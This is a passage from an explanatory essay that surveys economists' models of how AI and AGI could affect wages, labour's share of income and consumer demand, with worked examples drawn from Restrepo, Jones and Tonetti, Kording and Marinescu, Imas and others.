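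With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage falls 64%, from about 1.40 at the beginning to 0.50 after the collapse. Trammell objects that the final level is arbitrary. As he describes the method, Korinek and Suh fit a standard equation to today's economy and then let people and machines become perfect substitutes while holding one of the equation's parameters fixed. Holding a different combination of parameters fixed would fit today's economy just as well and could put the final wage almost anywhere. Trammell says he has confirmed with Korinek that nothing in particular justifies their choice.

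Trammell's objection is convincing about the level of wages. Korinek and Suh assume that one unit of capital does the work of exactly one worker in any automated task. In Trammell's own model, the price of a robot could be high or low, and wages followed it. His objection is weaker against the finding that workers can stop being scarce before machines can do everything. That finding depends on how much capital there is for each worker.

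The outlook for wages is worse when Korinek and Suh add minerals in fixed supply, which receive 10% of income, to their model. Wages then peak after about ten years even in the slow-automation scenario, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. The researchers also find that slowing automation on the way to AGI could benefit workers significantly, though the economy would give up a growing share of its output.

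### What a worker is worth in compute

If wages end up at the cost of the machine that could replace a worker, we need to know what determines that cost. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, one of the five on the *Wall Street Journal* panel who expected AI to reduce jobs, works out an answer in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI could do any kind of work with enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He counts the robots and energy needed for physical work as compute.

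He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, or without its price rising without limit. His examples are food, energy and science. Other work is supplementary, meaning growth can continue even if the amount of it never increases. He suggests this includes hospitality, crafts, literature and possibly the work of academic economists.

AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work. This seems to contradict Smith's argument from comparative advantage, in which AI keeps to its most valuable uses and leaves the rest to people. But suppose AI did half the bottleneck work and people did the other half. Only AI's half would grow with the supply of compute, so more and more compute would go to waste until its owners moved some of it into the human half. Restrepo compares this to trade between a large country and a small one. The large country makes both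 goods for itself, and its costs set the prices at which the small country sells.

To see what people earn then, take a job in which AI needs α units of compute to match one worker. If L people and Q units of compute do this job, the work completed is

L + Q/α

Multiplying by α gives αL + Q. The job gets done as if there were no people at all, only a somewhat larger amount of compute, to which each worker adds α units. The same holds for every job that AI shares in, so the whole economy has one pool of compute, part of it real and part of it people. Under constant returns to scale, doubling the pool doubles output:

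Y = A(Q + α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + …)

If one more unit of compute adds A to output, and a worker in a given job saves α units of compute, then one more worker in that job adds A × α to output, and that is the wage. People earn the most in whichever of their possible jobs has the highest α.

Before AGI, capital and labour made each other more productive, so more machines made each worker more valuable. In Restrepo's equation for the economy after AGI, their contributions are simply added together, so more compute raises output but no longer changes what a worker contributes.

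A small example shows how AI labour can affect pay. An economy of 100 people needs both paperwork and repairs, and its output is the square root of their product. AI needs one unit of compute to match a person at paperwork and four at repairs.

| Compute | Output | Wage | People's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 400 | 200 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 1,100 | 1.00 | 9% |
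| 40,000 | 10,100 | 1.00 | 1% |

Without AI, half the people do each job. With 400 units of compute or more, everyone does repairs, and AI does all the paperwork and any further repairs. One unit of compute then produces 0.25 units of output and a worker replaces four, so the wage is 1. It stays there however rich the economy becomes, and the labour share tends to zero. (People's share starts at 100% because this economy has no other capital.)

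People keep supplementary work because their wages are lower than the cost of the compute that could replace them. If the work paid more, firms would switch to AI, so these jobs may be secure but can't be a source of rising wages.

How soon the labour share would shrink depends on how much compute it takes to replace a person. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^21 operations per second for all the world's AI chips and 10^16 to 10^18 for one human brain. On those figures, the chips are equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 people, and the shift has hardly begun. But the chip estimate dates from 2023, and doing a person's job may take far less computing than a brain does. Epoch AI's estimate that chips shipped through 2027 could run at least 33 million frontier-model agents would not make sense otherwise.

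Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, turns the same idea into dollars. On tasks where AI can stand in for people, the hourly wage can't exceed

λ × k × r

where r is the hourly rent of a chip, k the chip-hours that AI needs for an hour of work, and λ the number of AI hours that match one human hour. With an H100 chip at $2 an hour, one chip-hour per hour of work and an AI as productive as the person, the ceiling is $2. Zhu's other combinations for frontier models run from $1 to $10. For small models on simple tasks such as sorting documents, the ceiling is between 5 and 20 cents.

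These figures are illustrations at 2024–2025 prices, and the chip-hours per hour of work are an assumption. But the formula shows that AI labour isn't free, because running each copy takes chips and power, which are limited and cost money. People often overlook these running costs and conclude that, because copying an AI costs almost nothing, AI labour will be free and wages will fall to zero.

### Why average wages could still be higher than today

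A ceiling of $2 an hour is hard to reconcile with another of Restrepo's results, that workers as a group earn more after AGI than before it. Restrepo proves this by imagining a zone without AI. If a representative 1% of the workforce moves there, under constant returns they can produce 1% of the economy's old output, and so earn their old pay. A competitive economy already arranges production as efficiently as possible, so the move can't raise total output, and the workers must have been adding at least as much in their current jobs as they produce in the zone. Their current pay equals what they add in those jobs, so it can't be lower than their old pay. In the example of paperwork and repairs, the wage doubles from 0.50 to 1.

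Zhu's ceiling is in dollars at today's prices, while Restrepo measures wages by what they buy. If AI does all kinds of work cheaply, goods become cheap too, and $2 an hour might buy more than a normal wage does now. One of Byrnes's readers made a similar point by asking in what units the price of AGI was supposed to be high or low. But much depends on which work AI takes over first. If it takes over bookkeeping decades before house building, bookkeepers' pay falls while their rent doesn't.

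The zone would also need land and energy. Restrepo accepts that AI firms could outbid it for them. In that case, his proof no longer holds for wages and shows only that total income from everything except compute, including rents, is higher than before. He expects AI to help expand the supply of both land and energy.

Equipment raises a similar problem. The economy Restrepo starts from has none, whereas today's workers depend on lorries, workshops and machines. If AI firms can outbid people for these, workers who retreat to the zone will be less productive there than they are now. Barnett's argument is about this shortage. He and Restrepo reach different conclusions largely because Restrepo assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce, while Barnett expects factories and roads, and later land and energy, to run short as well.

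### Gradual and sudden transitions

Even if wages end up higher, they may not rise smoothly. Restrepo distinguishes a compute-binding transition, in which firms know how to automate a job before they have enough compute to make it worthwhile, from an algorithm-binding one, in which compute is plentiful and firms automate each job as soon as AI can do it.

In the example, suppose AI can do both jobs from the start but compute arrives slowly. Until there are 100 units of compute, AI gradually takes over the paperwork, people move into repairs, and the wage stays at 0.50. Between 100 and 400 units, the wage rises to 1 because repairs become more valuable as the amount of paperwork grows. After that, AI starts doing repairs too, and the wage stops rising. Restrepo finds the same pattern in general when compute is the limiting factor. Pay for a particular skill may fall for a while as AI takes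 some of its tasks, but total wages rise throughout, and nobody's pay drops suddenly.

Now suppose there are already 4,000 units of compute, but AI can do only paperwork. Repairs limit output, and the wage is 3.16. When AI learns to do repairs, output rises from 632 to 1,100, and the wage falls by 68% to 1. This is still twice what people earned before AI, but those who took out a mortgage on a wage of 3.16 could struggle to repay it.

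In an algorithm-binding transition, high and rising pay doesn't mean that a trade is safe. Pay may be high because the trade is the only remaining bottleneck for other work, and the premium disappears once AI learns the last task that people with those skills can do. Restrepo considers this the riskier path and thinks the main policy question is how workers can share the risk.

In *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, Lichtenberg (2026) thinks the present looks more like the algorithm-binding case, citing pay in the building trades. Construction workers on data centres earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32% more than those on other projects, and some electricians earn $260,000. Their pay fits Restrepo's description of workers whose tasks AI can't yet do. But firms are hiring so many electricians because they want more data centres, which suggests that compute is also scarce.

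### Workers who pay for more workers

If 100 million skilled immigrants arrived in the United States at once, the number of private-sector employees would rise by about 74%. By the same equation as before, wages would fall by 17% if the amount of equipment stayed the same. If equipment then grew by 10% a year, wages would recover in about six years. The newcomers would produce inventions as well as goods, and growth might be unusually high for a decade or two, but their arrival would not cause another wave of immigration.

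If the 100 million workers are AIs instead, their earnings belong to their owners, who can spend them on more AI workers. The AI workforce then grows each year by

(earnings per AI worker × share reinvested) / cost of an AI worker

with earnings counted after running costs. If an AI worker costs $50,000 to build and clears $25,000 a year, and the owners reinvest all of it, the AI workforce grows by 50% a year. From 100 million, it reaches 759 million in five years. Human populations can't respond to profits in this way. Korinek and Suh note that raising a person takes so long that economists could treat the supply of labour as fixed.

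If new AI workers lower wages, they also lower the return on building more, so investors stop building them once an AI worker earns only enough to cover its cost. As in Trammell's robot model, pay then depends on the price of AI workers rather than their number. If that price keeps falling, human pay falls with it until people find work that AI can't do as cheaply.

Spending on compute is growing faster than any human workforce could. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* cites Korinek and McKelvey's estimate that this spending rose by more than 140% a year in the United States in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output rose by more than 2,000% a year. These figures don't prove that revenue from AI labour is already funding its expansion, because companies can also buy chips with money from investors or from their other businesses.

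Reinvestment could also raise wages if AI does research as well as production. In Korinek and Suh's model, when machines automate enough of both, technology and output grow faster and faster until they and wages become infinite in finite time. Korinek and Suh don't take this literally. They expect fixed resources to limit growth eventually, but they have no model that includes both accelerating growth and fixed resources.

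Restrepo finds no such explosion, partly because he takes the growth of compute as given rather than letting higher output fund more of it. In his version with AI scientists, output grows at the growth rate of compute multiplied by (1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 30% a year and β is 2, output grows by 45% a year. His equations also imply that production workers' pay grows by 15% a year, because better technology makes each of them more productive, even though their share of income tends to zero.

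So AI can be a manufactured good without pulling wages down. Wages fall if AI workers become cheap before research makes everyone more productive, or if AI outbids people for equipment, land or energy, but in either case AI has to be a close substitute for people. In one version of the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, AI replaces people in some tasks but complements labour overall, and wages rise. The result reverses only if the degree of substitution is well above the usual estimates. Those estimates come from earlier machines, though, none of which could do a whole job as Byrnes and Barnett imagine AI doing.

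## The view that AI does only part of the work and makes the rest more valuable

Byrnes and Barnett consider AI that can take any job. Many economists instead expect AI to do part of the work and people to do the rest. If these economists are right, the effect on pay depends on which tasks AI can do as well as on how much AI there is.

Take an economy that needs both design and building, with output

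Y = 1 / (1/D + 1/B)

where D is the amount of design and B the amount of building. Each of its 200 people can do one unit of either job. With 100 people in each, output is 50 and everyone earns 0.25. Nobody uses tools, so there is no capital lag. Then newcomers arrive, who either can do both jobs or can only design.

| Newcomers | Output if they can do both | Original workers' wage | Output if they can only design | Original workers' wage | Newcomers' wage |
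|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 600 | 200 | 0.25 | 150 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 1,800 | 500 | 0.25 | 180 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Newcomers who can do both jobs never change the wage, because they split between the jobs just as the original workers did. If 200 newcomers can only design, the original workers all move into building and their pay stays the same. Any further designers make builders scarce relative to designers, so builders' pay rises. It more than triples with 1,800 newcomers, but the shortage of builders also keeps output far lower than it would be if the newcomers could build too. Output can't exceed 200, the most the original workers can build.

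AI that did only office work would resemble the newcomers who can only design. The original workers gain because they can all build, but anyone who could only design would earn the same wage as the newcomers.

### The scarcest task limits output

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply this reasoning to the whole American economy. In the model of Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, output depends on many tasks, and firms give each task to people or machines, whichever cost less. If Yᵢ is the amount of task i, output is

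Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. In the design and building example, σ is 0.5. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and total output can't exceed the amount of the scarcest task, even with unlimited amounts of the others.

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

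(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The gain depends heavily on σ. The table shows the gain for software, which is about 2% of the American economy, and for all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy.

| σ | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, and give the gain from cognitive work as 18%. They base the 0.3 on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates include the switching of tasks from people to machines, so substitution between the tasks themselves must be harder. Jones and Tonetti also cite computers, whose share of income has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000 despite enormous growth in computing power. The share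 fell because prices dropped faster than use grew, a pattern that complementary tasks would produce.

A later article by Charles Jones also gives a gain of 19%, but for cognitive work that makes up half of all inputs, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The formula gives that answer when σ is 0.2. So quite different assumptions lead to a modest gain in output, provided that σ is low.

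The effect on pay is much larger. Once cognitive work is free, all the income goes to the suppliers of the other two thirds of inputs, who include the owners of buildings and machines as well as nurses and electricians. With σ at 0.3, they earn 78% more than before. This assumes the displaced office workers stay idle. If they moved into the remaining jobs, output would rise further, but the people already in those jobs would gain less.

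### Slow growth, then two opposite endings

Jones and Tonetti look at past automation to see how quickly such gains might arrive. They find that people did about two thirds of the tasks in American private business in 1950, and about a fifth in 2023. Productivity has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster on tasks that machines do than on tasks that people do. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, better machines for the tasks already automated would soon have stopped helping. The economy would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is the growth in output that extra capital and labour don't explain.

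These figures depend on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the 3.6-point gap shrinks to 0.1 points.

They then simulate a future in which automation produces new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as fast as they have in private business generally, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the current trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless there are essential tasks that only people can ever do.

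The estimates are still changing. Jones and Tonetti's January draft, which set σ at 0.5, estimated a gain of 19% by 2060. In the slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) puts that gain at 15%, and growth in the fast case at 13% by 2040.

For workers, whether machines eventually do every task matters more than how fast automation happens. If people always have to do 5% of tasks, perfect automation of the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6. Nearly all income then goes to workers, and capital's share falls towards zero. If machines eventually do every task, capital's share rises to 100%. In the simulation based on private business, growth is almost the same in both cases for the first 75 years. Even if the model is right, we could not tell from decades of growth figures which outcome to expect.

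### Why displaced workers should want better machines

Another economist, Benjamin Jones, focuses more on the people whose tasks AI takes. In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that they should hope AI is far better than they are, because a machine that is only slightly better would take their jobs without making the product much cheaper. A vastly better one would make the product almost free, so customers would spend their money on the things machines still can't do.

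Wolla's main historical case is farming, which he also used against the lump-of-labour fallacy. Farming employed 80% to 90% of American workers in the 18th century. Machines have since taken over most of that work, yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher. Corn now costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. Much of the difference pays for transport, packaging and shops, where people still do a lot of the work.

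The design and building economy can show how much better a machine has to be. Suppose that 100 people design and 100 build, each earning 0.25, and that a designer who switches to building is half as productive as an experienced builder. Suppose also that AI can supply any amount of design at a fixed cost.

| Cost of AI design, compared with human design today | Designers' pay | Builders' pay |
|---|---|---|
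| 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.20 (down 20%) | 0.31 (up 22%) |
| 68% | 0.17 (down 31%) | 0.35 (up 38%) |
| 34% | 0.25 (no change) | 0.50 (up 101%) |
| 4% | 0.41 (up 62%) | 0.81 (up 224%) |

At first the designers keep designing and have to match AI's price, so every improvement in AI lowers their pay. When AI costs about 69% of what designers originally charged, they can earn as much by becoming mediocre builders as by designing. After they switch, cheaper design makes their building work more valuable. Their pay returns to its original level when AI costs about a third of what they originally charged, and they are better off if it costs less.

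The same fall in the price of AI hurt workers in the models of Barnett and Zhu because AI competed with them in whatever work they could find, whereas here it can't build. The designers' losses also depend on how much skill they lose by moving to building. No fall in the price of AI would hurt them if they could build as well as everyone else, or help them if they couldn't build at all.

Benjamin Jones expects AI to be much cheaper than people wherever it succeeds, because computers are fast and electricity costs less than wages. He worries more about the speed of change. In 1830, English farm labourers rioted after threshing machines took their winter work, but there were few or no riots in areas with plenty of other jobs.

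Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to the tasks within a single job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job. Jones suggests that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise its pay, but that automating all of them lowers it, as he expects to happen to Uber drivers.

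### Intelligence and physical work

If AI handles everything done on a screen, displaced workers have to find work that isn't. Kording and Marinescu (2025) model this move in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. Their model has an intelligence sector, made up of work people can do remotely, and a physical sector, made up of work that someone has to do in person at a particular place. Surgeons, trial lawyers and classroom teachers belong to the physical sector, even though their work takes a lot of thought. During the pandemic, 60% of American workers could work remotely, so the intelligence sector could be large.

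Each sector has its own capital, and workers can move freely between them. The economy combines the two sectors' outputs, which are complements in the main version of the model. Better teaching materials help a class, for instance, but somebody still has to teach it in a suitable room. A cook can use a better recipe, but Kording and Marinescu know of no recipe that would dramatically increase how much people enjoy their food.

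Returns to intelligence therefore level off, or saturate. In the first table, the newcomers' wage, which is what an extra designer adds, falls from 0.25 when there are 200 designers to 0.06 when there are 600 and 0.01 when there are 1,800. As evidence from real economies, Kording and Marinescu point out that people with very high IQs are not proportionately more successful, and that science has needed ever more researchers to make the same progress. This supports diminishing returns, which economists expect of almost any input when the others stay fixed, but it doesn't show how much AI an economy could absorb before the returns become small.

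In this model, automation raises the output of the intelligence sector, which makes physical work more valuable, but it also pushes people into physical work, where they have to share the available tools and buildings. Under the production function used earlier, doubling the number of physical workers without adding equipment cuts what one more worker produces by 21%. Wages for that work then avoid falling only if physical output becomes at least 26% more valuable.

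In the baseline simulation, AI learns to do a growing share of intelligence tasks, but the amount of AI capital stays fixed. Wages rise at first because the gain in output outweighs the effect of workers crowding into other work. Once most people have left the intelligence sector, the crowding dominates and wages fall. People could therefore wrongly take early pay rises as a sign that wages will keep rising.

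Wages do not fall if AI capital doubles every six months. The intelligence sector's output then grows fast enough to keep raising the value of physical work faster than crowding lowers it. Wages rise for as long as automation continues. They level off some time after AI has replaced the last intelligence worker, because physical output eventually limits the whole economy and more intelligence adds almost nothing.

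Wages rise and then fall again in a simulation where AI capital doubles only every 24 months and the two sectors are substitutes. Substitutability makes the transition worse for workers because customers can replace in-person services with virtual ones, such as a live class with an online course, which hurts the people who have just moved into physical work. It is better for workers in the very long run, because wages can grow without limit after AI has taken over all intelligence work and physical output no longer holds the economy back.

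Doubling every six months means growing fourfold in a year. That is slower than the estimated growth of quality-adjusted AI output in 2024 and 2025, which was more than 2,000% a year and implies more than a twentyfold annual rise. As in Korinek and Suh's race between automation and investment, the outcome depends on whether capital keeps up with the tasks that AI takes over. However, their capital includes machinery and buildings, which firms can't add as quickly as they can add computing power.

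In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can lower wages only if it reduces the share of people who work in the intelligence sector, so if wages fell while that share held steady, automation would not be the cause. A fall in the share doesn't prove that wages will drop, since higher output may outweigh it. To protect wages, Kording and Marinescu suggest investing in physical capital and possibly taxing virtual substitutes for in-person services while automation is under way.

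### Sectors that change slowly

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that models like these can give reliable answers. He argues that AI is partly like more labour, partly like more capital and partly like higher productivity, but that none of the three describes it well. He compares it to having Star Trek technology land in your backyard and then having to fit it in with everything else you do. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, which over 30 years would make the economy about 16% larger than it would otherwise be.

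Cowen isn't pessimistic about the technology, but he thinks much of the economy, especially government and the industries it subsidises, will adopt AI slowly or use it badly. As faster sectors become more productive, their products get cheaper and the slow sectors take up a growing share of spending, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs would still depend on how fast the regulator approved them. He also expects people to become the weakest members of teams that include AI, so a cleverer model would add little to what the team achieves.

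Bottlenecks don't always raise wages. In the design and building economy, the bottleneck raises pay because builders are scarce and customers compete for them. A queue for drug approval also limits output, but it doesn't automatically raise anyone's pay, because companies can't hire more regulators. Workers in slow sectors may keep their jobs because AI is kept out, but they won't necessarily share the gains made elsewhere.

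### Robots

All these arguments are weaker if machines can also do physical work. If a robot could build for 0.30 in the first example, no builder could earn more than 0.30, however cheap design became.

Jones and Tonetti model robots like any other machine, as capital that takes over tasks at a pace set by past automation. They think people will probably keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Charles Jones also considers a future in which AI and advanced robots can do everything. Kording and Marinescu assume machines replace people much less easily in physical work, because robots improve more slowly than software. Benjamin Jones thinks robots able to insert drips or change hospital sheets are far off. Cowen doesn't mention robots, but slow adoption would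 delay them too.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes this timing. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. The blogger also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. On this view, energy and other physical limits will still slow the economy after 2030, but a shortage of human workers mostly won't.

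If robots could do the work of electricians and carers, bottlenecks would no longer raise those workers' wages. A low elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) would still restrain growth, as Jones and Tonetti say. But if energy were the scarce input, the extra income would go to the owners of power stations instead of the workers. Pay therefore depends as much on what robots can do as on anything in the equations.

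### The human touch

Even if robots could do every physical job, customers might still pay for human work because a person does it. Machines have been better than people at chess for decades, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Human chess has still become more popular, because people enjoy watching how well another person can play. Buyers of handmade furniture and concert audiences also care about how a person produced the work as well as the result.

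Relational work may be more likely to stay with humans. AI can recognise emotions, sometimes better than people can, but a dying patient may want the company of someone who feels something too. However, this preference protects fewer jobs than it seems to. Shoppers gave up friendly cashiers for self-checkouts, and taxpayers replaced accountants with software, because they wanted the groceries and the tax return more than the human contact. Tastes can also change, and future audiences might admire a piece of music because a machine wrote it.

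Some people think it is wrong for a machine to decide a prison sentence or fire a weapon, even if it would do so better than a person, because only a person can be responsible for the decision. Others believe we owe a defendant the judgement of another human. These arguments can hold however much AI improves, but only if they don't depend on results. Someone who wants human judges because they explain their decisions clearly would have to reconsider once AI explained them better.

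Restrepo replies that enough compute could outweigh the preference for human workers. A patient might prefer a human nurse to an equally skilled machine, but choose the machine if it were far more skilled and never left the bedside. In that case, the preference for people would raise the cost of replacing them but not prevent it.

His model also shows how much a strong preference matters. In the earlier example of paperwork and repairs, AI needed four units of compute to match a person at repairs, and the wage stopped rising at 1. The next example replaces repairs with care work.

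| Compute needed to match one carer | Highest wage | Total compute at which the wage stops rising |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 400 |
| 100 | 5 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 1,000,000 |
| No amount is enough | No limit | Never |

The wage is the same in every row until it reaches its limit. A carer whose work would take 10,000 units to match may therefore earn as much for decades as one whom no machine could ever replace. Restrepo's claim is an assumption about what people will accept, and that may differ between a hotel receptionist and a hospice nurse.

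Even if consumers insist on human workers, that doesn't guarantee good pay, because people who lose other jobs can crowd into the ones that remain. In this example, doubling the number of carers lowers their wage by 29% if the amount of compute stays the same and AI can't do care work. Moral rules may create even fewer openings. For example, a law that requires human judges protects judges' jobs but doesn't create work for displaced accountants.

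## The view that AI replaces workers but not customers

Even a job that AI can't do needs customers who can pay for it. Human newcomers are customers too. In the earlier example, 100 robots did the work of 100 immigrants, but the 66.7 units that the immigrants would have earned went to the robots' owners. If workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20, the immigrants buy 60 units of goods and the owners buy 13. Unless somebody else buys the other 47, firms have no reason to produce them. (Among human newcomers, the closest parallel is cross-border commuters, such as the Czechs who worked in German border towns in the 1990s and took their pay home.)

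### From Martin Ford to "Ghost GDP"

The software entrepreneur Martin Ford argued in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) that widespread automation must eventually send an economy based on mass production into decline, because the people who depend on jobs are "the same individuals who buy the products produced." Imas quotes this reasoning in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*

Imas illustrates the idea with a parable that the economist Tom Cunningham suggested to him. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners, who all live on fish and coconuts. The owners supply the nets and ladders, and each wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When someone invents nets that fish by themselves, the workers all move to picking coconuts, and cheaper fish may leave them better off. Then someone invents a machine that picks coconuts, and the workers no longer earn wages. The machines could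 produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines sit idle.

The parable leaves out that the workers could work for one another. They are still hungry and can still fish by hand. In Restrepo's imagined zone without AI, people in this position produce for each other and earn their old pay. The islanders can't do that if the owners control all the nets, trees and fishing grounds. Ford's conclusion therefore depends on who controls these resources, as well as on machines that can do every job.

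The argument reached the stock market in February 2026 with *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028 that the investment research firm CitriniResearch developed with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. In the memo, American unemployment is 10.2% and shares have fallen 38% since October 2026. Companies have laid off office workers and spent the savings on AI, which has improved and allowed more layoffs. People without jobs spend less, so companies that sell to consumers also replace workers with AI. A product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 driving for Uber, and people like her push down other drivers' earnings. Because white-collar workers account for about three quarters of discretionary spending, their reduced spending hurts the rest of the economy and then threatens the $13 trillion mortgage market.

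CitriniResearch presents this as a scenario, not a prediction. Commentators in the memo call the underlying problem "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy.

### Where the money goes

Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, replies that every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of somebody's income. If a data centre does the work of 10,000 office workers, its owners receive the money. They spend some of it and save the rest, and their savings finance investment. Technology companies in the scenario also create a lot of demand by still spending hundreds of billions on data centres. He also thinks the supposedly unstoppable spiral would slow because customers buy more services as AI makes them cheaper.

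In the scenario, a company cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Half of the $30 million that staff lose goes to AI suppliers, and the other half becomes profit or lower prices, so none of it is lost. But if the people who receive the $30 million spend only 20 cents of each extra dollar, whereas the staff spent 90, consumption falls by $21 million. If the AI suppliers instead put their $15 million into new data centres, total spending falls by only $9 million.

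Albrecht is right about the accounting, but income equals output even in a depression. If people try to save more than firms want to invest, sales fall and firms cut production. Incomes then fall until people can afford to save only as much as firms invest, which leaves the economy smaller.

His own figures show how much investment it would take to avoid this. He considers a fall in the labour share from 56% to 46%. At the spending rates above, consumption would fall by 7% of output, or about $2 trillion a year in the $28 trillion economy he describes. The largest technology companies in the scenario spend $600 billion to $800 billion a year on data centres. Even if all of that spending were new, it would replace less than half of the lost consumption.

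Lower interest rates usually help to fill the rest of the gap in spending. When people want to save more, borrowing becomes cheaper, more projects are worth building, and owners have less reason to put off spending. Albrecht's reply fails if interest rates can't fall far enough or the central bank doesn't let them.

### How far output could fall

Imas calculates what would happen if no savings returned as investment. In his model, firms produce only what people will buy. Everyone buys a certain amount regardless of income, which he calls baseline consumption, and then spends part of each further dollar. Output is

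Y = baseline consumption / (1 − average MPC)

The division accounts for repeated rounds of spending, since whatever one person spends becomes another person's income. The average MPC depends on how much of national income goes to workers and how much to owners. Imas uses an MPC of 0.9 for workers and 0.2 for owners. Before AI, workers receive 60% of income and baseline consumption is 38:

average MPC = 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.62

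Y = 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100

AI then cuts prices by 30% and the labour share to 5%. People already have most of what they want, so baseline consumption rises only to 40:

average MPC = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235

Y = 40 / (1 − 0.235) = 52.3

Output almost halves, although the economy could produce more than before. Workers' income falls from 60 to 2.6. Owners now receive 95% of all income, but they are only 24% richer because the economy has shrunk so much.

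Imas bases the small rise in baseline consumption on the history of lighting. The price of light has fallen about 40,000-fold since 1800, but people don't use 40,000 times as much of it. His result doesn't depend entirely on this assumption. If people spent the same amount on baseline goods at the new prices, baseline consumption would rise to 54, and output would still fall to 71.

The same equation gives the labour share at which output starts to shrink.

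| Baseline consumption after AI | Output shrinks if the labour share falls below |
|---|---|
| 38 | 60% |
| 40 | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 80 | Never |

One reason Imas gives for doubting a contraction is that the labour share would have to fall a very long way first. That is true only if lower prices lead people to buy much more. With his own figure of 40, a fall of three percentage points would be enough. A better reason for doubt is the model's assumption that owners save 80 cents of each extra dollar and nobody invests any of it.

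### A floor under interest rates

Imas therefore adds investment to the model, and the slump gets worse. Investment starts at 15% of output, but after the labour share collapses, investment would have to exceed 50% to keep the economy at its old size. Firms don't want to build that much for customers who have no money, so output falls to about 37.

We can reproduce his result with a baseline consumption of 23 and firms that always invest 15% of output. At first, baseline consumption of 23, further consumption of 62 and investment of 15 add up to 100. When the average MPC drops to 0.235, output is

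Y = 23 / (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) = 37.4

The slump is deeper than before because firms that sell less also build less.

Lower interest rates could prevent this by making people save less and firms invest more. The natural rate is the interest rate at which total spending is just enough to buy everything an economy can produce with full employment. A fall in the labour share pushes the natural rate down, because more income goes to people who save. But savers can hold cash, which pays zero, so a central bank can't push rates far below that. If the natural rate is below the lowest rate the central bank can set, people go on trying to save more than firms will invest, and output falls.

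Investing half of an economy's output may not be absurd, though. In Korinek and Suh's model, households saved 56% of output, which protected wages during rapid automation. Machines that can do most jobs may earn enough to justify investment on that scale. AI's owners currently have plenty of projects to invest in. In the third quarter of 2025, America's largest technology firms invested more than they earned from operations for the first time, according to Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026).

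Imas thinks a contraction is unlikely. He expects AI to take over work gradually, and he points out that people keep finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel. New products give rich owners something to buy and firms something to invest in. He also expects governments to act before output shrinks. He would like a public fund to own part of the country's capital and pay everyone dividends from stakes that nobody could sell. He thinks weak demand will probably slow growth from AI but not reverse it. However, he warns that many people could lose their livelihoods even while output grows.

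Gries and Naudé (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity*, had already built a growth model in which weak demand can hold back the economy while AI improves. They wanted to explain why many rich countries had very low unemployment but stagnant wages and productivity, and rising inequality. That pattern is only weak evidence for a shortage of demand, because it would also appear if few firms had yet adopted AI. Gries and Naudé discuss slow adoption as a reason for the lack of job losses.

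### Why firms might not stop

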